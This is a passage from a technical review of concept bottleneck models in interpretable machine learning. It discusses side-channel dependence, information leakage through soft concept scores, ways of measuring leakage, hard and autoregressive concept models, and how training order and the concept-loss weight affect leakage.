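Setting this to 5% with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043, so a measured SIS of 60% has a 95% interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%. Debot and Marra give 58% to 62%, and their revised version keeps these figures. For an error of two percentage points, the bound is 2 · exp(−0.8), or about 90%, so it guarantees only about 10% confidence. A 95% interval that narrow would need about 4,600 inputs. The mistake affects only this illustration, but a gap of a few points between two models compared on 1,000 inputs may be noise.

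A bigger problem is that the SIS depends on how common each label is. If only 10% of the photographs show cuckoos, the average of the side channel falls to 0.14, bottleneck mode still outputs "not a cuckoo" every time, and the SIS rises to 90%. Yet the model is the same, and no beak score can change any of its labels. A high SIS is informative only if it clearly exceeds the agreement reached by always outputting the same label, which here is also 90%.

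In one of Debot and Marra's experiments, a model adds two digits and gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each of the 19 possible sums. A model that always answered "no" would be right for 18 of the 19, so they allowed for this imbalance by counting the two modes as agreeing only if all the answers matched. They used the ordinary score for their experiments on faces.

The SIS can also make a model look more dependent on its side channel than it is. For models whose side channel is a vector, Debot and Marra generally used the average vector in bottleneck mode. If a feature is always −1 or 1, its average may be 0, a value that did not occur in training. The task predictor's output may then change because the input is unfamiliar. Models trained with a penalty on disagreement between the modes instead learned a suitable constant during training. Part of the difference in SIS between the two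 groups may therefore come from the choice of constant.

The completeness score of Havasi and colleagues compares how much information about the label the concepts carry with how much the concepts and the image carry together. Debot and Marra describe a linear model in which every concept has a weight of zero and one side-channel unit determines the label. If that unit contains only information that the concepts also contain, the completeness score is perfect even though the model ignores its concept scores.

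Leakage measures can also miss a bypass, because they examine the concept scores and not the route to the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated two such measures for four designs. An energy-based model, which scores combinations of image, concepts and label, had the lowest values, 0.0017 and 0.0000, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary bottleneck. Its concept scores contained almost no extra information because the model predicted the label from the image, so the scores didn't need to carry any.

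### Interpretable inputs and an interpretable predictor

Debot and Marra distinguish two properties that people often conflate when they call a model "interpretable". A model has representation interpretability if its predictions come only from inputs people can understand, which in their framework means the concepts. It has functional interpretability if people can understand the calculation that turns those inputs into a label, for instance because it is a linear layer, a logic rule or a small decision tree.

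A linear layer that puts all its weight on one unlabelled unit is easy to read, but the user learns from it only that the label depends on that unit. A large neural network that receives only concepts has understandable inputs, but its calculation is opaque. A strict bottleneck guarantees understandable inputs if its scores do not leak. The CEM as Debot and Marra build it guarantees neither understandable inputs nor a readable calculation.

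The two properties can conflict. Consider two concepts and a label that is true when exactly one of them is true, a function known as XOR. The concepts determine the label completely, so I(Y;X|C) = 0. But a linear predictor that says "yes" when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is positive cannot compute it. The two cases that need a "yes" require

w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0

and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two that need a "no" require

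b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which contradicts the first result.

A side channel solves the problem if it supplies one combination of the concepts. Let z be 1 when both concepts are true, and let the model say "yes" when c₁ + c₂ − 2z exceeds 0.4:

| c₁ | c₂ | Correct answer | z | Score in default mode | Score with z at its average, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
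| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

If all four cases are equally common, default mode is always right and bottleneck mode is wrong only on the last, so the SIS is 75%. Debot and Marra's own solution puts "c₁ but not c₂" and "c₂ but not c₁" in the side channel. The linear layer then only has to add these two units and can give the concepts no weight. Bottleneck mode then gives the same answer for all four cases, and the SIS drops to 50%, although accuracy in default mode is still perfect.

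XOR was also one of the benchmarks Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used when they introduced the CEM. CEMs and hybrid models did better on it than models with one score per concept, and all of them used a linear task predictor. The two concepts fully determine the XOR label, so this advantage cannot come from filling gaps in the concept set. A small neural network given only the two concepts would also solve the task.

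### Experiments on faces and sums

Debot and Marra compared five side-channel models: a residual model with a neural network as its task predictor, a residual model with a linear one, a CEM and the two rule-based reasoners. They rounded concept scores to 0 or 1 and prevented label-prediction errors from training the concept encoder, so the scores could carry little extra information. They repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

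One dataset was CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "blond hair" and "beard". The models had to predict "male", "young" and "attractive" using the remaining attributes as concepts, but those attributes do not fully determine the answers. The other was MNIST-Addition, in which the input is two handwritten digits, the concepts are the digits' values, and the label is their sum, so the concepts are sufficient to determine the label.

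Models trained only for accuracy had a low SIS on both datasets. On MNIST-Addition, this included the CEM and the residual model with a neural network, even though their task predictors could have learned to add the digits. When Debot and Marra penalised use of the side channel, these models reached high accuracy without relying on it. A likely reason they relied on it without the penalty is that errors in predicting the label trained the side channel directly but could not train the concept encoder. The side channel could also compensate when the concept encoder misread a digit.

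On this task, the linear residual model and the Deep Concept Reasoner were either very accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. The reason is the same as for XOR. A linear output for "the sum is 5" must classify the pairs (0, 5) and (1, 4) as positive and (0, 4) and (1, 5) as negative, and adding up these requirements again produces a contradiction.

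This trade-off depends partly on the format of the output. If the model instead picked the sum s with the highest score, a linear predictor could work without a side channel. It could score each sum as 2s(a + b) − s², where a and b are the two digits. This score is linear in the digit concepts and always highest at the correct sum. For the digits 1 and 4, it is 25 for a sum of 5 and 24 for sums of 4 and 6.

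The Concept Memory Reasoner should have avoided the trade-off. In bottleneck mode it applies all its rules and predicts "yes" if any of them does, so two rules would be enough for XOR, but it did no better than the linear models. Debot and Marra then gave it rules from decision trees trained on the true concepts and labels, and it reached near-perfect accuracy and a near-perfect SIS. The original model had therefore failed to learn the right rules, although its design allowed them.

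In the most accurate linear residual model trained on CelebA without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unlabelled side-channel units. With the penalty, large weights belonged to recognisable concepts such as "gray hair". Accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it, so the model trained without it was much harder to understand but only 0.19 percentage points more accurate. The weights alone are weaker evidence than the SIS, because a unit with large values can have a strong effect through a small weight.

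## Leakage, or extra information inside the concept scores

A strict bottleneck has no side channel, so the prediction relies on the input entirely through the concept layer, as Koh and colleagues write. But a soft score for a yes-or-no concept can take any value between 0 and 1, and the values in between can carry information unrelated to the concept.

Take the thousand photographs from the cuckoo example, where "cuckoo" applies to exactly the long-tailed birds and the beak agrees with the tail in 90% of cases. Suppose that a strict bottleneck has one concept, "curved beak", and outputs these scores:

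| Bird | Photographs | Score for "curved beak" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| curved beak, long tail | 450 | 0.9 | cuckoo |
| curved beak, short tail | 50 | 0.6 | not a cuckoo |
| straight beak, long tail | 50 | 0.4 | cuckoo |
| straight beak, short tail | 450 | 0.1 | not a cuckoo |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies every beak correctly, so its concept accuracy is 100%. But the score also reveals the tail. A task predictor is always right if it outputs "cuckoo" for 0.9 and 0.4 and "not a cuckoo" for 0.6 and 0.1, although the beak alone would allow only 90% accuracy. Even a predictor with a single cut-off can reach 95% with the cut-off at 0.75, missing only the 50 straight-beaked cuckoos.

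A user who reads "curved beak 0.6" will take it as mild doubt about the beak, but in this model it means a short tail. Suppose an expert confirms that the beak is curved and sets the score to 1. If the task predictor treats 1 like 0.9, the label changes from the correct "not a cuckoo" to the incorrect "cuckoo". Replacing all thousand scores with the true values lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 90%.

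The gaps between the scores can also be too small to notice. Scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01 would give a sufficiently flexible task predictor just as much information. Using them instead of scores of 0.99 and 0.01 that don't depend on the tail raises the average concept loss (cross-entropy) only from 0.010 to 0.011, but lowers the lowest possible task loss from 0.325 to zero.

### Two definitions

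Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage. Task leakage means that the score for concept i contains more information about the label than the concept's true value does:

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)

Inter-concept leakage means that it contains more information about some other concept j than the true value does:

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

In the cuckoo example, the true beak gives 0.53 bits of information about the label and the score gives 1 bit, so the task leakage is 0.47 bits. If "long tail" were also a concept, the same scores would show inter-concept leakage.

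In information theory, a representation is sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information that the input holds about that concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. The concept loss rewards sufficiency but does little to enforce minimality, which helps explain why ordinary training permits leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga cites *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2026) for the point that accurate concept predictions do not guarantee an effective bottleneck. The layer has few units, but nothing limits each unit to information about its own concept.

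Minimality is hard to achieve even for a model without any hidden code. Suppose one species can only be photographed from far away, so its beak is blurred in the pictures. The encoder will be less certain about the beak and might output 0.7 instead of 0.99. The lower score correctly reflects this uncertainty, but it also gives some information about the species.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds a training penalty on the information that the concept layer holds about the input, while preserving what is relevant to the task. This should remove irrelevant detail from the scores, but it seems less suited to removing task leakage, which is by definition information about the label.

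### The experiments of 2021

The first direct evidence came from knee x-rays. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reduced the concept layer to a single concept and trained a separate model for each of the ten. A single concept, such as bone spurs, should predict the severity of arthritis poorly. For comparison, they trained a predictor on the true value of the same concept. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on the severity scale, with the single-concept results averaged over the ten concepts:

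| What the severity prediction uses | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Scores, both parts trained together | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Scores, encoder trained first | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Scores, parts trained separately | 0.68 | 0.44 |

When both parts were trained together, one score did almost as well as all ten, and much better than the true concept it was named after. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that this model had no concept bottleneck. They considered the scores from the other two training orders comparable to the true concepts. However, when the encoder was trained first, the score had a lower error than the true concept in nine of the ten cases and an equal error in the tenth. This suggests that a little information was leaking in that model too.

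They also estimated how much each concept contributed to the predictions on CUB, and compared the results with those for a predictor that uses the true concepts. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the model whose encoder was trained first and 0.24 for the one whose parts were trained together. The second model's explanation of which concepts mattered for a species would therefore be quite different from one based on the true concepts.

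Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when label errors have not shaped the encoder. They removed every 4 and 5 from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", for which the correct answer was now always no. After freezing the encoder, they trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities.

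The true concept values never vary, so a predictor that reads them can only guess whether a digit is odd. But the second network was right 69% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "4" and "not a 4", and different digits lie at different distances. Both scores correlated with an image's position along the main direction in which the images vary (−0.72 and −0.67), and that position is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

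In a smaller synthetic task, the input had two features and each example belonged to one of three concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The scores of an encoder trained only on those concepts predicted it with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% that a network reached using the features directly. Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the scores and saw that the encoder had distorted the original data only slightly. Restricting the scores to the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function distorted the data more, and accuracy fell to 89.5%. The concepts were the same in both cases, so a concept model's accuracy depends partly on design choices unrelated to its concepts.

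Another experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. The third number affects the label only when the other two differ in sign, so a predictor that knows only the two concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.875. (Mahinpei and colleagues give the maximum accuracy as about 83%, but the network they trained on the true concepts got exactly 75%.) A bottleneck model with only these two concepts, trained jointly, predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the sign of the missing number with an AUROC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing.

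A model with a side channel can still leak information through its concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled unit, much like a small side channel, to represent the missing concept, but it did not reliably do so. Its AUROC for that concept averaged 0.4 and varied by 0.4 between runs. The two labelled scores still predicted the missing concept with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

They also tested concept whitening, which removes correlations between the units of the concept layer. It did not stop leakage either, partly because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has zero correlation with its square, even though the number determines the square.

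### Which part of the image a score depends on

Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that models could score the length of a bird's bill without needing to see it, and that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps. A map that covers the correct body part can therefore mislead, because the model may use the same pixels for several unrelated concepts.

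This evidence has two weaknesses. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that saliency methods may not suit concept models. Also, training on CUB does little to make a network use the leg's pixels, since all birds of a species have the same concept labels. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns that without tests on other kinds of data, such as images with individual concept labels, people may wrongly assume that these models cannot use the right pixels.

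Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, replaced saliency maps with direct changes to the input. They define a concept's local region as a smallest set of input features that fully determines it, such as the pixels showing the beak. A model respects locality if changes outside this region leave the concept's score alone. They measure this in three ways:

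- Locality leakage is the largest change in a score that an adversary can cause by altering only features outside the region.
- Locality intervention compares real examples that share the same true value for a concept, and takes the largest difference between their scores.
- Locality masking covers the region of an unrelated concept and records how much the score changes. Covering the concept's own region serves as a comparison.

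The adversary may produce images unlike any real photograph, so a poor result on the first measure might matter little in practice. The second measure avoids this problem. For the four cuckoo scores it is 0.3, the gap both between 0.9 and 0.6 and between 0.4 and 0.1. But an honest encoder that gives less certain scores to blurred photographs would also show a gap.

Raman and colleagues found that many common concept models do not respect locality, even when the data offers no shortcut to learn. They treat this as a separate problem from leakage, and either can occur without the other. If every curved-beaked bird in a dataset had a long tail and every straight-beaked bird had a short one, an encoder could compute a perfect "curved beak" score from the tail. The score would contain no extra information, but it would be wrong for a curved-beaked bird with a short tail.

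### Measures of leakage

Researchers proposed several ways to measure leakage in 2025. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) use two scores that correspond to the two definitions. Their concepts-task score measures excess information about the label, and their interconcept score measures excess information about other concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead take all the concepts together and estimate how much the scores add for someone who already knows the true values:

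I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores. Each classifier's average log loss estimates one of the two terms, and the first loss minus the second is the estimated leakage. For the cuckoo scores, this is 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 bits, which equals I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y).

The two approaches agree here because the score also reveals the beak perfectly. In general they are related by

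I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y) = I(Y;Ĉ|C) − I(Y;C|Ĉ)

The last term is the information about the label that the true concept contains and the score has lost. Comparing the totals therefore subtracts this loss from the leakage. Suppose four equally common species cover every combination of two beak types and two tail types, and the "curved beak" score actually reports the tail. The beak and the score each give one bit about the species, so comparing the totals gives zero leakage. The conditional measure gives one bit, which is correct, because someone who already knows the beak learns the tail from the score.

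The conditional measure has a different blind spot. The encoder computes the scores from the input, so they cannot add more about the label than the input itself does:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ I(Y;X|C)

For a complete concept set, the right-hand side is zero, so the measure is zero whatever the scores contain. With species-wide labels on CUB, the true concepts determine the species. If a model's "red wing" score encoded the species directly, the measure would still be zero, although a comparison for that single concept would show a lot of leakage. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing their estimate by I(Y;X|C) to get the fraction of the information missing from the concepts that has leaked into the scores. For a complete set, this ratio would be zero divided by zero.

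The estimates also depend on which type of classifier is used. Makonnen and colleagues tested three types on artificial data, varying the amount of extra information in the scores across 30 levels. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, followed the true trend most reliably. Random forests often produced negative values, which are impossible for a quantity of information and occur because both terms are estimates.

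*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) uses "leakage" to mean decisions that relevant information does not support. Its Irrelevant Concept Contribution measures how much of a decision comes from concepts irrelevant to it. It should detect a model that uses "is a 4" to decide whether a 7 is odd. It would probably miss the cuckoo scores, because a curved beak is relevant to being a cuckoo and the problem is the extra information in its score. The paper reports that models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on common image datasets using only relevant concepts that support the decision.

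People who want to correct a model's concepts mainly need a leakage measure that predicts the effect of their corrections. Parisini and colleagues tested this on eight datasets and found that their two scores strongly predict how models behave under intervention. This correlation does not show that the leaked information itself makes interventions fail, and Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that it does. Makonnen and colleagues did not test interventions. They measured leakage they had built into artificial data and, in a preliminary experiment, leakage that arose when the two parts of a bottleneck model were trained together. In that experiment, their leakage estimate fell as the weight on the concept loss rose, as they had expected.

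### Hard scores

Leakage uses the values between 0 and 1, so the obvious defence is to remove them. Havasi and colleagues train the task predictor on true concept values, so it never learns to use intermediate values such as 0.6. To classify a new image, their hard model draws many sets of yes-or-no concepts according to the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting label predictions.

In the cuckoo example, such a task predictor learns that 90% of curved-beaked birds and 10% of straight-beaked birds are cuckoos. For a score of 0.6, it assigns "cuckoo" a probability of 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.58. The predicted label, "cuckoo", is wrong, but a model that uses only beak shape should make this error. Overall accuracy returns to 90%.

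Drawing each concept separately causes a new problem. Suppose that a photograph shows either fur or scales and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. Independent draws produce an animal with both a quarter of the time and an animal with neither another quarter. The task predictor has never seen such animals. Havasi and colleagues solve this with an autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts in sequence and takes the earlier ones into account:

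p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) · p(c₂|x,c₁) · … · p(cₖ|x,c₁,…,cₖ₋₁)

If the model draws "fur", it can then give "scales" a probability near zero. When an expert corrects a concept, the model gives more weight to the draws that fit the correction, so the other concepts change too, including those earlier in the sequence. On CUB, the models compared as follows:

| Model | All 112 concepts right at once | Species right |
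|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, parts trained together | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard scores | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard scores, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model nearly matched the soft model on species and was far better on concepts. Its accuracies on the two are similar, probably because every species has its own fixed pattern of concepts. A model that gets all 112 concepts right has in effect identified the species, and the early concepts in the sequence may be enough for it to fill in the rest.

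With a lower weight on the concept loss, the soft model labelled 82.1% of the birds correctly while getting all the concepts right for only 0.1%. Havasi and colleagues write that this is possible only if the scores leak, but a model that was right 94% of the time on each concept, with independent errors, would also get all 112 right for about 0.1% of images, and it could still often recognise the species from so many mostly correct clues. Their interventions are better evidence of leakage. As they replaced scores with true values, the hard models became more accurate, but the soft models whose parts were trained together became less accurate and still mislabelled birds after receiving every true concept.

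For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of yes-or-no units (100 for CUB) to the autoregressive model. With only some of the concepts available, this combined model matched the soft model's accuracy. Correcting concepts still helped, although on CUB it helped less than in a model with the full set until the expert had corrected a few groups of concepts. The side channel did better here than in the hybrid models, perhaps because its unlabelled units were also limited to yes or no.

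A hard score can leak through its errors, although Parisini and colleagues regard hard models as free of leakage by definition. They are right about a hard score that is always correct, because it equals the concept's true value. But suppose that an encoder judges the beak by the tail and outputs 1 for long-tailed birds and 0 for all others. It gets 90% of the beaks right, which many people would consider good concept accuracy. Its score contains one bit of information about the label, compared with 0.53 bits for the true beak. If a task predictor has learned from true concepts that curved beaks mean cuckoos, it will label every bird correctly from these scores, and correcting the beaks will again lower its accuracy to 90%.

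A large number of hard concepts can also predict a label even if they are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues created concepts by dividing images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 at random, using arbitrary weighted sums of the pixels. With 100 such concepts, a network could tell odd digits from even ones 78.3% of the time from their yes-or-no values and 92.4% of the time from soft scores. Only the difference of about 14 points is leakage under the definitions above, since the concepts' true values already allow 78.3% accuracy. But a user who saw only the accuracy could not tell these concepts from useful ones.

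### Random and mislabelled concepts in post-hoc models

The same problem affects post-hoc models, which convert the features of a frozen network into concept scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues explained in theory how random scores can preserve all of a network's information, and tested this on CIFAR-100 and other image sets. Accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the original network. Models with the same number of named concepts were only slightly more accurate.

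Schmalwasser and colleagues then looked for reasons why named concepts might be wrong. Developers of post-hoc models rarely have concept labels for their own images, so they either learn the concepts from a different, labelled collection or have another AI model label the images. The researchers tested both approaches on artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. For each model, they compared two task predictors. One learned to predict the 36 classes from the model's own concept scores, and the other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes.

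| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, which matches images with text | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
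| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictor was almost perfect in every row because it could adapt to whatever the scores contained. The correct rule works only when the "striped" score represents stripes, so it failed when the scores represented something else.

One cause of failure is a shift between the two sets of images. Stripes on an abstract pattern may produce different features from stripes on a small square. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate the size of the shift by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of datasets, the estimate correlated above 0.9 with the actual error of the concept scores. Developers can calculate it without concept labels for their own images.

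The other cause is systematic mislabelling. If a labeller reports a boat whenever it detects water, the "boat" score will learn to respond to water. Random errors, by contrast, largely cancel out during training, which is why the model with 25% wrong labels still learned its concepts almost perfectly. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure how labelling errors correlate with the network's features, as well as the size of the errors.

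This correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and they name Grounding DINO as the preferred labeller because its correlation was the lowest. It also had the highest concept accuracy of the three. But applying the correct rule to its scores gave the right class only 4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a labeller that usually marks concepts absent can be right most of the time and still miss the ones that identify the object.

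## Independent, sequential and joint training, and the weight on the concept loss

Errors in predicting the label can shape the concept scores during training, or the task predictor can learn to use any extra information the scores contain. Which of these can happen depends on the order in which developers train the model's two parts. Koh and colleagues compared three orders in 2020, and later work on strict bottlenecks mostly uses one of them.

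### The three orders

Independent training treats the two parts as separate tasks. The concept encoder g learns to predict the concepts from images, and the task predictor f learns to predict the label from the true concepts:

g minimises L_concept(g(x), c)

f minimises L_task(f(c), y)

Sequential training produces the same encoder. Developers then freeze it, compute its scores for the training images and fit the task predictor to those scores:

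f minimises L_task(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed

Joint training updates both parts together to minimise the usual weighted sum, L = L_task + λ · L_concept.

| | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses that train the encoder | concept loss | concept loss | concept loss and task loss |
| Task predictor's input in training | true concepts | scores from the finished encoder | scores from an encoder that is still changing |
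| Task predictor's input at test time | concept scores | concept scores | concept scores |

Under joint training, two forces act on each concept score:

∂L/∂ĉ = ∂L_task/∂ĉ + λ · ∂L_concept/∂ĉ

For a bird with a curved beak and a short tail in the cuckoo example, the concept loss pushes the "curved beak" score up towards 1. If the task predictor treats a high score as evidence for "cuckoo", the task loss pushes the score down, because this bird is not a cuckoo. The score settles where the two effects cancel, so it depends on the tail as well as the beak.

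Sequential training stops the task loss from influencing the concept scores, but the predictor still learns from soft scores and can use any extra information they carry. Mahinpei and colleagues, for example, told odd digits from even ones using scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5". *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol" because no task gradient reaches the concepts. Its sequential model reached 72.09% accuracy on CUB with 16 concepts and 73.75% with all 112. Sixteen yes-or-no concepts can form 65,536 patterns, which might be enough to separate 200 species, but the predictor may also have used extra information in the scores, since blocking the gradient does not prevent this.

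An independently trained predictor cannot learn to use leaked information because it sees only true concept values during training, as in Havasi and colleagues' hard models. Espinosa Zarlenga uses independent training as his baseline for minimal leakage.

This protection has a drawback at test time, because the predictor has learned only from correct concepts. Suppose that an encoder outputs hard beak scores that are right 80% of the time, whatever the tail. An independently trained predictor gives a bird scored as curved-beaked a 90% chance of being a cuckoo. The actual chance is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 74%, and a sequentially trained predictor would learn this from the scores. Adjusting for the encoder's errors is not leakage, so higher accuracy under sequential training does not by itself prove that the scores leak.

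### The errors Koh and colleagues measured

The 2020 results for the three orders were as follows. X-ray errors are typical errors (root mean square), and the concept errors for the ordinary network come from linear probes of its features:

| Model | X-ray severity error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
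| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the x-rays, the independent model was slightly worse than the other two bottleneck models. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten concepts with their true values, it became the best of the three, because its predictor had been trained on true values.

On the birds, joint training reduced species error by more than four percentage points and also had the lowest concept error, so these figures alone show no disadvantage. In experiments on CUB by Galliamov and colleagues, joint training raised species accuracy from 63.9% to 70.8% with soft scores, but only from 64.4% to 65.0% with hard scores. Concept accuracy was 95.6% in all four models. Most of the benefit of joint training therefore seems to depend on scores between 0 and 1. With species-wide labels,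 the true concepts already determine the species, so the extra information in these scores probably makes up for concepts that the encoder got wrong.

Koh and colleagues' joint model for birds had another advantage over the independent model, which was that its task predictor took logits as input instead of probabilities. When they trained a joint model whose predictor took probabilities, its species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but correcting concepts worked better. They suspected that squashing the logits into the range from 0 to 1 made training harder. The squashing may also have reduced leakage.

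Logits also complicate interventions, because a concept's true value is 0 or 1, and neither has a finite logit. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to its 5th or 95th percentile in the training data, and thought this improvised choice might partly explain why corrections helped the sequential and joint models less.

### What λ does at its limits

As λ approaches 0, joint training becomes the training of an ordinary network with one narrow layer, and nothing ties that layer's units to the concepts they are named after. As λ approaches infinity, joint training becomes sequential training, in which the concept labels alone determine the encoder and the task predictor learns from the encoder's scores.

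Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The two values are closer than they look, because λ multiplies a sum over all concepts. The bird dataset has 112 concepts, so a λ of 0.01 gives the average concept loss a weight of 1.12. On the x-rays, a model trained with a λ of 0.01 made slightly larger errors after Koh and colleagues replaced its concept scores with the true values.

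Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, published results that show both limits. One of their tasks was to identify handwritten digits from shape concepts such as "large length" and "small width", which are far from sufficient. Another was CUB with 45 of the 112 concepts. The table gives accuracies for models with a neural task predictor:

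| Training | Digit | Digit concepts | Species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, hard scores | 46.3% | 89.9% | 56.1% | 94.8% |
| Independent, soft scores | 45.1% | 89.9% | 53.7% | 94.8% |
| Sequential | 52.3% | 89.9% | 65.2% | 94.8% |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 56.1% | 90.6% | 64.1% | 95.0% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 95.0% | 87.9% | 69.4% | 94.8% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 98.2% | 83.4% | 72.3% | 94.2% |
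| Ordinary network | 100.0% | – | 84.4% | – |

With a λ of 100, joint training gives about the same result as sequential training. With a λ of 0.1, the digit model comes close to an ordinary network, although its concepts are supposed to be too crude to identify the digits. Lowering λ from 100 to 1 reduced concept accuracy by less than three points and raised digit accuracy by 39 points. The sequential bird model scored more than 11 points higher than the independent one with the same encoder, so the whole gain came from how its predictor used the soft scores.

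### The price of a hidden code

The cuckoo example shows why a λ that seems high may not prevent leakage. The four scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 encode the tail as well as the beak. An encoder that outputs exactly 1 for curved beaks and 0 for straight ones has a concept loss of zero. Switching to the four scores raises the average concept loss to

0.9 · ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 · ln(1/0.6) = 0.146 nats

A nat is the unit that results from natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. In return, the task predictor can identify every cuckoo, which removes the task loss that remains when it knows only the beak:

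0.9 · ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 · ln(1/0.1) = 0.325 nats

The four scores therefore give a lower total loss whenever λ · 0.146 is less than 0.325, or λ < 2.2.

The encoder can greatly reduce the concept loss from the same code by moving the scores closer to 0 and 1. With scores of 0.999, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.001, the concept loss is 0.0019 nats, and the code lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 170. Moving the scores another ten times closer raises the threshold to about 1,700. For any finite λ, the code lowers the total loss if the scores are close enough to 0 and 1. As λ increases, the scores approach the true concept values, but they can still reveal the tail completely.

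A large λ can stop the leak if something also limits the precision of the scores. Suppose the model rounds them to one decimal place. The code that adds least to the concept loss then uses the scores 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. It adds 0.0105 nats, so using it raises the total loss when λ is above 31. With two decimal places, the threshold is about 323.

Limiting the task predictor can have the same effect. A logistic predictor that reads the probability can't respond very differently to 0.99 and 0.999, and in this example a λ of 5 is enough to make exact scores the best choice. If it reads logits, these become 4.6 and 6.9. Logits have no upper limit, so the encoder can raise those of the 900 typical birds as far as it needs to and leave the other 100 at a moderate value. Even this simple predictor then gains from the code at any λ.

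These calculations compare the best possible models. In practice, gradient training may never find a very fine code, and the task predictor may not be flexible enough to decode it. The amount of leakage that remains at a high λ therefore has to be measured in experiments.

### How leakage changes with λ in practice

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained bottleneck models jointly on artificial data, bird photographs and skin lesions, with the weight on the concept loss, λ, ranging from 0.001 to 10 or more. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. At low λ, models that used logits leaked about as much as those that used probabilities, but raising λ reduced leakage less in the logit models, so their minimum was higher.

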